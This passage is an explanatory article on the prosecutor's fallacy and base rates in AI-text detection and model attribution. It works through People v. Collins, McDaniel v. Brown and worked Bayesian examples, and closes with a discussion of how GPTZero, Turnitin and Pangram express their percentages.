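# The prosecutor's fallacy in AI detection and model attribution

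## The probabilities behind a match

The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a suspect is very probably guilty because the evidence would be unlikely if the suspect were innocent. The name comes from criminal trials, and the best-known early example is *People v. Collins*, a 1968 California case. Anyone who uses a test to trace an item to its source may be tempted to make the same mistake. Publishers, security firms and AI companies now use such tests to judge whether a machine wrote a text, which company's model produced an answer or a program, and whether one company built its model by copying another's.

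Readers and reporters took *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, to be AI-written. Ballard published it herself in February 2025, a British edition followed in November, and Hachette planned an American one for May 2026. According to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, the founder of the detection company Pangram ran a test that suggested AI had generated 78% of the text. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Hachette dropped the American edition after what the publisher called a thorough review, a day after The New York Times presented it with evidence of AI use. Ballard denied using AI and said that someone she had hired to edit the book may have introduced it. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), Hachette also pulped the British copies.

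Attribution to a particular model can be wrong. On March 11, 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared without a developer's name on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. People speculated that it came from the Chinese startup DeepSeek. Reporters questioned the chatbot for Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, and its answers described a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025. A week later, the model turned out to belong to the phone and electric car maker Xiaomi, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. Security firms attribute programs in much the same way. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Arctic Wolf observed over 22,000 distinct files in malware collections that triggered AI-focused search rules, and it listed "DeepSeek-derived artifacts" among their contents.

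Accusations of copying involve the most money and politics. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Earlier that month, three American security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of the same thing (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless and said distillation was a common practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). An accuser may have account records that show who queried its model and how often. The probabilities below apply when the accuser relies instead on a similarity between two models.

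### Detectors, fingerprints and watermarks

A detector is a program that uses features of a text's wording, such as how predictable the words are to a language model, to estimate whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes this task as an inverse problem, in which the detector must work backward from the words to the process that generated them.

A fingerprint is an unintended pattern in a model's outputs or weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that helps distinguish the model from others. *Shy Girl* raised the question of whether a person or a machine wrote a text, whereas fingerprints are used to identify which machine did. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) looks for such patterns in the structure of programs.

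A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer puts into a model's outputs so that someone can recognise them later. A developer might make the model slightly favour words on a secret list, then count how many of those words a text contains. As Schnell points out, a watermark changes the distribution of the machine's text. It therefore creates a difference between sources, whereas detectors and fingerprints depend on differences that already exist.

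Any of these tools can produce a match, which means that an item has the features the test associates with a given source. From that point on, the reasoning is the same for all of them.

### Two probabilities that look alike

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true, written P(A | B) and read "the probability of A given B". Kaye and Stern (2025) illustrate it with two tosses of a fair coin in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American judges. If at least one toss came up heads, three equally likely outcomes remain (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads), so the probability of two heads given at least one is 1/3. But the probability of at least one head given two heads is 1. Treating one of these probabilities as if it were the other is called transposition.

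For an item that has matched, the two numbers that people confuse are these:

- The **match probability** is the probability of finding the match if the item came from some other source, P(match | other source).
- The **source probability** is the probability that the named source produced the item, given the match and all the other evidence. If the match is the only evidence, this is P(named source | match).

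A test's developer can measure the match probability by running the test on items of known origin. A publisher or a court wants the source probability. Such testing alone cannot provide it, because it also depends on the base rate, which is how common the named source is among the items that could have been tested.

Base rates and match probabilities are easy to confuse because both are percentages of some population. In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) distinguish them with the example of a woman called Joan. She has a briefcase and a job in a tall building, and someone has to judge whether she is a lawyer. The base rate is the percentage of women in the building who are lawyers, while the percentage who own briefcases is what they call an incidence rate, the frequency of a trait that is only evidence for the answer. A match probability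 is an incidence rate among the other sources.

A match probability also depends on the reference population, the set of alternative sources on which it was measured, and can change a great deal with that choice. Using a population frequency as the match probability assumes that the true source, if it is not the suspect, is a random draw from that population as far as the trait is concerned. Kaye and Stern note that this step needs justification, and that not all statisticians would accept it. In the case of Hunter Alpha, answers that describe a Chinese model make an American developer less likely, but they do not help separate DeepSeek from Xiaomi. The problem may be more general with code. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* warns that many models learned from overlapping collections of programs and may have inherited a similar mixture of styles. A signature that is rare among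 human programmers could then be common among rival models.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a match favours the named source. It is the probability of the match if the named source produced the item, divided by the probability of the match if another source did. For a test with a yes-or-no result, it equals the sensitivity (the share of the source's own items that the test correctly flags) divided by the false-positive rate (the share of other items that it wrongly flags). The false-positive rate of such a test equals the match probability if the reference population is the right one.

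Bayes' rule connects the likelihood ratio to the source probability. Write S for "the named source produced the item", N for "another source produced it" and E for the match. There are two ways to compute the probability that S and E are both true. One can start from S and ask how often a match follows, or start from E and ask how often the source is S:

$$P(S)\,P(E \mid S) = P(E)\,P(S \mid E)$$

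Dividing by P(E) gives the probability of S after the match, and the same steps work for N:

$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E)}, \qquad P(N \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid N)\,P(N)}{P(E)}$$

Now divide the equation for S by the equation for N. P(E), the overall frequency of matches, appears in both and cancels:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid N)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(N)}$$

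Posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. "Prior" and "posterior" mean before and after taking the match into account. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b), so odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. An item's prior probability should be the base rate, adjusted for any other evidence about the item, such as a draft history or a confession.

The odds form separates the likelihood ratio, which a laboratory can study, from the prior odds, which depend on the particular case. Kaye and Stern give the example of a bloodstain of type A, which 42% of people have. If the defendant has type A blood, the stain is certain to match if it is his and has a 42% chance of matching if it is someone else's, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.42, or about 2.4. (The guide prints 2.31, a slip that does not affect its conclusions.) If the prior odds are even, the match raises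 the probability that the blood is his to 70%. If the prior odds are 1 to 10, it raises that probability to only about 19%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but in the second the defendant is still probably not the source.

### A worked example in counts

Suppose a signature appears in 95% of model M's texts and in 1 of every 1,000 texts from other sources. An archive holds 100,000 texts, including 100 by M. Someone draws a text from the archive at random, tests it and finds the signature. How likely is it that M wrote the text?

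Of M's 100 texts, 95 carry the signature. Of the other 99,900, one in a thousand does, which is about 100 texts.

| | Signature present | Signature absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts by M | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other texts | about 100 | about 99,800 | 99,900 |
| All texts | about 195 | about 99,805 | 100,000 |

The text is one of the 195 in the "signature present" column, and M wrote 95 of those, so the source probability is 95/195, or about 49%. Only one in a thousand of the other texts has the signature, but there are so many of them that they make up the remaining 100. Inferring a source probability of 99.9% from that one-in-a-thousand rate would ignore how many other texts there are.

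The odds form gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.001, which is 950. The prior odds are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 950 to 999, which is a probability of 950/(950 + 999), or about 49%.

A likelihood ratio of 950 is strong evidence, but the probability that M produced a matching text is still close to 50% because the base rate, M's share of the archive, is so low. If M's share were larger, the same test would give a higher probability.

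| Texts by M, out of 100,000 | True matches | False matches | Source probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 99 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 90 | 99% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 50 | 99.9% |

Sensitivity also matters, although people who quote a match probability often omit it. If the signature appeared in only 10% of M's texts, the original archive would yield 10 true matches and the same 100 false ones, and the source probability would fall to about 9%. The claim that "only one other text in a thousand has this signature" would still be true. Kaye and Stern make the general point that the false-positive probability alone does not fully measure the value of a positive finding.

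### The prosecutor's fallacy and its mirror image

The prosecutor's fallacy is transposition applied to evidence. From

$$P(\text{match} \mid \text{other source}) = p$$

it infers

$$P(\text{other source} \mid \text{match}) = p$$

and hence that the source probability is 1 − p. An older name, which appears in *Lies Damned Lies and Expert Witnesses* (1996), is the fallacy of the transposed conditional. Despite the usual label, defence lawyers have made the error as well, as *The Prosecutor’s Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes.

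Thompson and Schumann heard the reasoning from an experienced deputy district attorney, who insisted that the probability of guilt is one minus the frequency of the matching trait. If the defendant and the perpetrator share a blood type found in 10% of the population, the chance of guilt would be 90%. Thompson and Schumann responded by applying the same rule to briefcases. Suppose that every lawyer owns a briefcase, and so does one person in ten in the general population. Under the prosecutor's rule, any man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer, which is absurd because non-lawyers far outnumber lawyers.

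In the archive, the fallacy turns a match probability of 0.1% into a source probability of 99.9%. The 0.1% is about 100 matching texts out of the 99,900 that M did not write. But the chance that M did not write a matching text is about 100 out of all 195 matches. The fallacy divides the 100 texts by 99,900 instead of 195.

The fallacy gives nearly the right answer when the prior odds are even. In the last row of the second table, M wrote half the archive, and the source probability is 99.9%, the figure the fallacy would have produced for every row. Someone who reads a match probability this way is in effect assuming that the accusation was as likely as not to be true before the test. That may be reasonable if other evidence had already singled the item out. For a text from a large archive with no other evidence against it, the assumption overstates the prior odds by a factor of 999.

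The defence attorney's fallacy is the opposite error of dismissing a match as irrelevant because many others would match too. In the archive, the argument would be that about 100 texts by other sources carry the signature, so its presence in this one means nothing. That count is correct, but the match still raises the chance that M wrote the text from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 2. A missing signature is informative too. M wrote only 5 of the about 99,805 texts that lack it, so such a text has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being M's. A match that is inconclusive alone can also become decisive when combined with other evidence. If independent evidence had already put the chance that M wrote the text at 10%, the same match would raise it to 99%.

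Both arguments can be wrong about the same suspect. Thompson and Schumann wrote them out for an experiment, using an imaginary murder in a city of 200,000. The victim had wounded the killer with a knife, and the blood at the scene is of a type that one person in 100 has. A detective notices a neighbour wearing a bandage and puts the probability of his guilt at 10%, then learns that he has this blood type. In the prosecution argument, the 1% of people with the blood type is transposed into a 1% chance that the blood came from someone other than the suspect, which leaves a 99% chance of guilt. In the defence argument, 2,000 people in the city have the same blood type, so the match gives only a one-in-2,000 chance of guilt and has little relevance.

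With prior odds of 1 to 9 and a likelihood ratio of 100, Bayes' rule gives posterior odds of 100 to 9, or a probability of 92%. The defence's one in 2,000 would be about right if the police had picked the man at random from the whole city, but he was a neighbour of the victim and had a fresh bandage. The prosecutor's method overstates the probability by only seven percentage points here, because the detective already had some reason to suspect him. In the archive, where the base rate is the only prior reason to suspect a text, the same method overstates the probability by about 51 points.

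## People v. Collins and how the error got its name

Malcolm and Janet Collins stood trial in Los Angeles in November 1964 for robbing a woman of her purse. The prosecutor had trouble proving they were the robbers, so he asked the jury to consider how rare a couple like them must be. California's highest court reversed Malcolm's conviction in 1968. Crump (2024), in *The New People v. Collins*, calls the decision a staple of evidence casebooks.

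### The robbery and the trial

According to the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968), Juanita Brooks was walking home through an alley in the San Pedro area at about 11:30 a.m. on June 18, 1964, when someone she had neither seen nor heard pushed her to the ground. She looked up and saw a young woman with blond hair running away. Her purse, which held $35 to $40, was gone. John Bass, who was at the end of the alley, saw a white woman with a dark blond ponytail run out and get into a yellow car. The driver, a Black man with a moustache and beard, passed within six feet of him.

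Janet Collins worked as a housemaid in San Pedro. Her employer testified that Janet wore a blond ponytail on the day of the robbery and that Malcolm picked her up in a light yellow car at about 11:30. The next day, Malcolm paid $35 in traffic fines. He told the police that he had won the money gambling, but Janet said it came from her earnings, which were no more than $12 a week. When officers came to the house to arrest the couple, Malcolm ran out of the back door, and they found him in a neighbour's closet.

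The identification evidence was weaker. Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm. Bass identified Malcolm in court, but admitted he had been uncertain at a police line-up, when Malcolm had no beard. Malcolm said he had shaved it off on June 2, more than two weeks before the robbery, although there was testimony that he still had it on June 19. Brooks and Bass both remembered a woman in dark clothes, but the defence presented evidence that Janet wore light ones. The Collinses said they had driven straight from Janet's workplace to a friend's house.

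### One chance in 12 million

To strengthen the identification, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor from a state college, who explained the product rule: the probability that several independent events all occur is the product of their separate probabilities. Events are independent if one occurring does not change the probability of another. For example, a die has a 1/6 chance of landing on two, so the chance that it does so twice in a row is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36.

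The prosecutor then had the instructor apply the rule to six traits of the robbers, using probabilities that the prosecutor proposed himself. Fairley and Mosteller (1974), in *A Conversation About Collins*, reprint the list:

| Trait | Prosecutor's probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
| Man with moustache | 1/4 |
| Girl with ponytail | 1/10 |
| Girl with blond hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with beard | 1/10 |
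| Interracial couple in car | 1/1,000 |

Their product is

$$\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{12{,}000{,}000}$$

If the figures were right and the multiplication valid, one in 12 million would be the match probability, meaning the chance that a couple picked at random has all six traits. As the court understood the argument, the prosecutor wanted the jury to infer that there was only one chance in 12 million that the Collinses were innocent and another such couple had committed the robbery. He also called his figures conservative and said that the real chance of "anyone else besides these defendants being there" with every similarity was something like one in a billion.

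The jurors began deliberating on the afternoon of November 24, took five ballots, and convicted both defendants of second-degree robbery just before noon the next day. Only Malcolm appealed. On March 11, 1968, six of the seven justices voted to reverse his conviction. The seventh, Justice McComb, voted to uphold it but gave no reasons.

### What the court found wrong

No one had measured how common yellow cars or ponytails were. The prosecutor asked the instructor for the probability that a car was yellow, and when the instructor said he could not give one, the prosecutor supplied the figures himself. The court doubted that anyone could ever collect proper figures, because no statistician could work out afterwards the reference population, meaning the people and cars that might have been at the scene.

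Fairley and Mosteller, who wrote their article as a dialogue between a lawyer and a statistician, were more hopeful. The lawyer suggests counting the people who pass street corners near the scene at about 11:30 in the morning, or asking the motor vehicle registrar what fraction of cars are yellow. The statistician agrees that the prosecutor could have done at least that. As an illustration, a survey of this kind might have put the frequency of such couples between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which would make them at least 120 times as common as the prosecutor claimed.

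The court also objected to the multiplication, because the prosecution had offered no proof that the six traits were independent. Most men with beards also have moustaches, so multiplying 1/4 by 1/10 makes the combination look rarer than it is. Similarly, a couple consisting of a Black man and a blond woman is almost certain to be interracial, so the last item on the list, with its factor of 1/1,000, counts much the same fact again.

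For traits that are not independent, the correct rule is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Fairley and Mosteller use a group of two young men and three old men to show why multiplying the separate probabilities of two traits can fail when the traits are not independent. The only plumber in the group is one of the old men. The chance of picking an old man at random is 3/5, and the chance of picking a plumber is 1/5. Multiplying these gives 3/25 for an old plumber. The correct calculation multiplies 3/5 by 1/3, the chance that an old man is a plumber, which gives 1/5.

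They also use this rule to read the prosecutor's list more generously. They start at the bottom, with 1 in 1,000 couples who drive being interracial. Perhaps 1 in 10 of those couples included a Black man with a beard, 1 in 3 of the remaining couples included a blond woman, and so on up the list. The answer is still 1 in 12 million, and the multiplication is valid. The 1/10 figure also makes more sense as a share of interracial couples, because bearded Black men made up perhaps 2% of the population. But the instructor had explained the rule for independent events, and the figures would have been guesses under either rule.

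The calculation also assumed that the eyewitnesses were accurate. The court pointed out that the driver might have worn a false beard as a disguise, or that the woman might have been a light-skinned Black woman with bleached hair. Brooks saw the woman running away but could not say whether she had a ponytail. It was also disputed whether the Collinses fitted the description, since Malcolm claimed to have shaved before the robbery. Fairley and Mosteller add that the prosecutor chose the traits after the fact. They cite the legal scholar Alan Cullison, who thought the list fitted the defendants better than it fitted what the witnesses had established about the robbers.

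Finally, the prosecutor drew the wrong conclusion from his number. Even a perfect calculation could only have shown how often a random couple has the six traits. The court said the jury needed to know which of the few such couples, if any, had committed the robbery. This is the only fault in the argument that is transposition. The prosecutor could still have made it with excellent survey data, a valid multiplication and flawless witnesses, and avoiding it would not have given him evidence for the six figures.

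### The chance of a second couple

In an appendix, the court accepted the figure of 1 in 12 million for the sake of argument and asked how likely the area was to contain another couple with the Collinses' traits. Let p be the probability that a random couple has these traits, and N the number of couples who might have been at the scene. The court treated the couples as independent random draws, so the product rule applies.

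The probability that a given couple lacks the traits is 1 − p. The probability that all N couples lack them is therefore (1 − p)^N, and the probability that at least one couple has them is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

For exactly one couple to have the traits, that couple must have them, with probability p, and the other N − 1 must all lack them, with probability (1 − p)^(N−1). Any of the N couples could be the one, so

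$$P(\text{exactly one}) = N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the probability that more than one couple has the traits. The witnesses had already seen one such couple, so the court divided by the probability of at least one:

$$P(\text{more than one} \mid \text{at least one}) = \frac{1-(1-p)^N-N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

If N is 12 million, the chance that no couple has the traits is about 0.368, and the chance that exactly one does is also about 0.368, which leaves 0.264 for more than one. The chance of at least one is 0.632, so the chance of more than one, given at least one, is 0.264/0.632, or 0.418, which the court reported as approximately 41%. On the prosecution's own figures, there was therefore a large chance that a second couple fitted the description.

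Fairley and Mosteller object that this result depends on setting N at 12 million, although the court had said that N could not be determined. A probability of 1 in 12 million does not imply that there are 12 million couples. Any particular sequence of ten coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024, but that does not mean the ten tosses were made 1,024 times. If the robbers came from a small area with 250,000 couples, the chance of a second matching couple would be only about 1%.

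They are right, and the court's wording made the problem worse. It wrote that N, the number of couples, was more than several million and that the probability of a second couple with the traits soon exceeds 40% as N reaches that size. By the court's own formula, the probability is about 16% for 4 million couples and reaches 40% only at about 11.4 million. Different assumptions could also make the probability much higher. If there were 250,000 couples and 1 in 25,000 had the traits, Fairley and Mosteller calculate that the odds in favour of a second such couple would be about 2,200 to 1.

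### The chance that the Collinses did it

Even if there was a second couple, the Collinses could still have been the robbers. To find the probability that they were, suppose that before anyone considers the six traits, the Collinses and N other couples are all equally likely to be guilty. The prior odds against the Collinses are then N to 1. Suppose also that the robbers certainly had the traits. The likelihood ratio is 1/p, and Bayes' rule gives

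$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{not guilty}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{1}{p}\times\frac{1}{N}=\frac{1}{Np}$$

Turning the odds into a probability gives

$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{match})=\frac{1}{1+Np}$$

Np is the expected number of other couples who match by chance. If Np is 1, the Collinses are, on average, one of two equally good candidates, and their probability of guilt is 1/2.

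Queen Mary University of London's *Did the Prosecutor get it right?* gives an example in which Np is much larger. A suspect called Fred has a blood type that 1 in 1,000 people share, and any of 10 million men could have committed the crime. About 10,000 of them have that blood type. With no other evidence against him, Fred is no more likely to be guilty than any of the others, so the probability of his guilt is about 1 in 10,000. The prosecutor in the example puts the probability of his innocence at 1 in 1,000.

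With p at 1 in 12 million, the two calculations for the Collinses give these results:

| Number of couples (N) | Chance of a second matching couple | Chance that the Collinses were the robbers |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1% | 98% |
| 4 million | 16% | 75% |
| 12 million | 42% | 50% |
| 24 million | 69% | 33% |

(N includes the Collinses in the court's formula and excludes them in the other, which makes no visible difference at this scale.)

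The court's 41% is the probability that another matching couple exists, though it is easy to mistake for the probability that the Collinses are innocent. The probability that they are the guilty couple is 50%. The court confused the two questions at the end of its appendix, where it concluded that the area might well contain a second matching couple and that there was a very substantial likelihood that a couple other than the Collinses was at the scene. Its calculation supports only the first conclusion.

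Dividing the suspicion among the matching couples does not by itself turn 41% into 50%. Fairley and Mosteller mention this approach in a footnote, where the Collinses are guilty if they are the only match and may still be guilty if there are others. If all the matching couples are equally likely to be guilty, the court's model with 12 million couples gives the Collinses a 77% chance of guilt.

The remaining gap arises because the two calculations start from different facts. The court started only from the fact that at least one couple had the traits. The formula 1/(1 + Np) also includes the fact that the Collinses, a couple chosen without regard to their looks, turned out to have the same traits as the robbers. A randomly chosen couple is more likely to match in a city with several matching couples than in a city with one. Learning that the Collinses match therefore makes it more likely that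 other matching couples exist, which lowers the probability that the Collinses are guilty.

The formula also lets us compare the faults in the prosecutor's argument. With 12 million couples, correcting the transposition alone raises the probability of innocence from 1 in 12 million to 1 in 2. If we then allow a 10% chance that the robbers did not look as the witnesses described, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/p, and the probability of guilt falls only from 50% to 47%. But if 1 couple in 12,000 had the traits instead of 1 in 12 million, we would expect about a thousand other matches, and the probability of guilt would be about 0.1%. The invented figures could therefore distort the result far more than an honest mistake by the witnesses.

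All these results leave out the rest of the evidence. Suppose a juror thought the $35 in fines and the conflicting explanations for the money were 20 times as likely if the Collinses were guilty as if they were innocent. With 12 million couples, this evidence would raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%.

Crump objects to the court's complaint that the mathematics could not prove guilt by itself, because no single piece of evidence has to prove the whole case. Crump argues that the result is defensible but the court's reasoning was wrong by today's standards, and that the court should have weighed the value of the probabilities against their tendency to mislead. A measured match probability could have helped the jury, but the prosecutor did not have one, so there was little value to weigh against the risk of misleading them.

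Crump also thinks the court described the prosecutor's evidence and argument one-sidedly, and the opinion itself contains some support for this. The prosecutor said his figures were only illustrations, invited the jurors to use their own, and asked the defence lawyer what figures would be reasonable. But he also told the jury that he had supplied mathematical proof of guilt, and it is hard to treat "one in a billion" as an illustration.

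### How the fallacy got its name

The *Collins* court described the error in 1968 but did not name it. Thompson and Schumann named it the prosecutor's fallacy in 1987, after hearing a deputy district attorney's argument about blood types. Their list of cases does not include *Collins*. They also named the defence attorney's fallacy after an argument they first heard from a criminal defence lawyer.

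They also distinguished the prosecutor's fallacy from a mistake that the researcher David Eddy had found among doctors. Eddy's doctors learned that a test is positive in 90% of patients who have a tumour, and most of them concluded that a patient with a positive test has a 90% chance of having a tumour. With H for the hypothesis and D for the evidence, the two errors are

$$\text{Doctors: } P(H\mid D)=P(D\mid H)$$

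$$\text{Prosecutor: } P(H\mid D)=1-P(D\mid \text{not } H)$$

The doctors used the test's sensitivity as the answer, while the prosecutor used one minus the false-positive rate. Both left out the base rate, and someone reading an AI detector's accuracy figures could make either mistake.

Thompson and Schumann thought that the prosecutor's shortcut would often do little harm when the prior probability was near 50%, or when fewer than about 1% of people shared the trait. But even when the trait is much rarer than that, a low prior can cancel out the small match probability. In *Collins*, the prosecutor's figure was 1 in 12 million, and the probability that the defendants were guilty could still have been 50%.

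The prosecutor's fallacy can help the defendant when the prior probability of guilt is high. Suppose the other evidence makes guilt 80% likely, and the defendant then matches on a blood type that 10% of people share. Thompson and Schumann calculate that the probability of guilt should rise to 98%, but the fallacy gives only 90%. For this reason, Kaye's *False, But Highly Persuasive* (2009) calls the name "prosecutor's fallacy" "less than felicitous".

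Another objection is that the name covers too much. Richard Suss argued in 2023 that Thompson and Schumann's definition extends to many invalid accusations that are not errors about base rates or Bayes' rule. *Collins* illustrates one such error. If a prosecutor multiplies the probabilities of dependent traits and subtracts the result from one, the answer can be badly wrong even when the prior odds are even. Another is inferring that a man committed a crime because he left a trace at the scene. His blood may be there for an innocent reason, and correcting the base rate for who left it will not settle that. Thompson and Schumann say in a footnote that their calculations apply only when the criminal's identity is the sole issue.

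It is therefore useful to reserve "transposition" for the confusion of two conditional probabilities, and to check separately for errors in the match probability or in the step from source to guilt.

### The US Supreme Court's definition

The US Supreme Court drew these distinctions in *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010). A Nevada jury had convicted Troy Brown of raping a nine-year-old girl in 1994. The state's DNA expert, Renee Romero, testified that Brown's DNA matched semen from the girl's underwear and that 1 in 3 million people in the general population would share that profile. The prosecutor then asked whether the likelihood that the DNA was not Brown's could fairly be given as ".000033", and Romero agreed that this was "not inaccurate". In closing, the prosecutor told the jurors that they could be 99.999967% sure.

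The justices defined the prosecutor's fallacy as the assumption that the random match probability is also the probability that the defendant was not the source of the DNA. They also described a further error, treating the probability that the defendant was the source as the probability of guilt. Those two probabilities are the same only if there is no innocent explanation for the DNA.

The state conceded that Romero had committed the fallacy. Two lower federal courts had ruled that, without the unreliable DNA testimony, the evidence was too weak to convict Brown. The Supreme Court reversed the second ruling because the DNA match remained powerful evidence even though Romero had overstated it. The justices did not decide whether the testimony had made the trial unfair, because Brown had raised that argument too late. They sent the case back for the lower court to consider his complaints about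 his trial lawyer.

Before the decision, Kaye had calculated how much difference the transposition made. A match probability of 1 in 3 million gives a likelihood ratio of 3 million. If the other evidence left the odds at 1,000 to 1 against Brown being the source, the match would change them to 3,000 to 1 in favour, a 99.97% probability that he was the source. Kaye would have excluded the testimony as poorly explained and conceptually flawed, but the numerical error was small.

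The choice of reference population mattered more. The 1 in 3 million figure applied to people unrelated to Brown, but he had four brothers, two of whom lived near the scene. Romero put the chance that a brother would match at 1 in 6,500. Laurence Mueller, a professor of ecology and evolutionary biology who reviewed the testimony for Brown, put it at 1 in 263. If Brown and the two nearby brothers were equally likely suspects beforehand, 1/(1 + Np) with N = 2 and p = 1/263 gives a 99.2% probability that Brown was the source. At a match probability of 1 in 3 million, it would take about 23,000 unrelated men to add as much doubt as those two brothers.

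The court noted evidence that both brothers had been sober and had gone to bed early that night, so treating them as equally likely suspects would overstate the doubt. But the same arithmetic applies to AI models, because a rival model trained on the same data as the suspect model, or on the suspect's outputs, is more like a brother than a stranger.

Lower courts have since cited the definition. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* summarises a ruling that relied on *McDaniel v. Brown* to find that a trial court had wrongly admitted DNA testimony that amounted to the fallacy. Expert witnesses in Britain generally avoid the problem by commenting on the evidence in light of each side's version of events and leaving the court to decide which version is true, as the University of Dundee's *Probabilities for propositions* explains.

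Even with that division of labour, a lawyer can transpose the expert's number later. The legal blog 600 Camp's *Lies, damn lies, and statistics* describes a robbery trial, *United States v. Johnson*, in which an expert correctly testified that 1 person in 4,100 would match the DNA on a bandana as strongly as the defendant did. In closing, the prosecutor called this "the 1 in 4,100 chance that it's not him", and the defence did not object. Among a million people, about 244 would match that strongly.

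## What a detector's percentage says about one document

The expert in *Johnson* at least told the jury what the figure of 1 in 4,100 counted. A teacher who pastes an essay into an AI detector may see only "98% AI-generated", to use Schnell's example. Most people would read that as a source probability, a 98% chance that AI wrote this essay, but it may be something else. Even if the vendor means it as a probability, it depends on the share of AI texts in the vendor's test data, and that share may be very different in the teacher's class.

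### Four meanings of 98%

Schnell lists several quantities that a detector might display as a percentage. These four are easy to confuse:

| The 98% may be | What it would mean for the essay |
|---|---|
| A posterior probability | AI wrote 98% of the essays in this population that look like this one |
| A rescaled model score | The detector's output was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more AI-like |
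| A share of the text | The detector labelled 98% of the sentences as AI |
| A percentile | 98% of the human texts in some reference collection scored lower |

Only the posterior is the probability that AI wrote the essay given the detector's result, which is what the teacher wants to know. The share of the text flagged as AI is an estimate of how much AI wrote, but a detector can flag nearly every sentence of an essay and be wrong about all of them.

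The percentile is closely related to a match probability. If 98% of human texts score lower than a student's essay, then 2% score at least as high. A teacher who infers a 2% chance that the student is innocent makes the same mistake as the prosecutor in *Collins*. Developers often use these percentiles to set a detector's threshold, the score above which it flags a text. *IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector for AI-supplied ideas, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of 80,000 human documents, so the detector flags 1% of human documents like those.

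### What GPTZero, Turnitin and Pangram report

GPTZero sorts each text into one of three classes (AI, Mixed or Human) and gives a percentage for its confidence in that class. A result of "100% AI" indicates high confidence that AI wrote the whole document, and GPTZero warns that the figure is not the share of sentences that AI wrote. The percentage is at least an attempt at the first meaning in the table. According to GPTZero's *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?*, a figure of 90% means the detector is right 90% of the time "on similar documents".

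Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, reports the share of a document's text that it labels as AI. Under the method it introduced for English papers in October 2026, a model scores each sentence from 0 to 1, and the percentage is the share of sentences that score above a threshold. Headings, lists, references and other text that is not ordinary prose are excluded. Turnitin shows only an asterisk for results from 1% to 19% because false positives are more common in that range, according to its *Using the AI Writing Report*. In papers of only a few hundred words, the result tends to be all or nothing, so a partly human paper may come out as entirely AI.

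Pangram also reports a share, but a broader one. A score of 50% means that half the document contains AI-generated or AI-assisted writing, according to Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026). A student who wrote an essay and then had a chatbot smooth out the paragraphs could therefore get a high score. The earlier version 2 of Pangram's API gave an average "AI likelihood", which Pangram replaced in version 3 with the fractions of text that are AI, AI-assisted and human.

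Programmers who use Pangram 4 also receive a score between 0 and 1. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* quotes the formula from the company's documentation, which is the probability of "AI-generated" plus half the probability of "AI-assisted". A score of 0.5 could mean that the detector assigns a 100% probability to AI assistance, or that it assigns equal probabilities to fully human and fully AI-generated text. Pangram warns that this score is not the probability of the displayed label, and that its "High", "Medium" and "Low" confidence ratings are not calibrated probabilities either.

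Vendors can also misinterpret these percentages. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, put the detector's false-positive rate for single sentences at around 4% and explained this as a 4% likelihood that a highlighted sentence might be human-written. If 4% is the share of human sentences that the detector highlights, the explanation confuses it with the share of highlighted sentences that are human. Suppose AI wrote 10 of a paper's 100 sentences and the detector highlights 9 of them. It will also highlight 4% of the 90 human sentences, or about 3.6, so about 29% of the highlighted sentences are human. In a paper with no AI writing, every highlighted sentence is human. The explanation would be correct if Turnitin had measured the share of highlighted sentences that were human, but that is not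 a false-positive rate.

### Calibration

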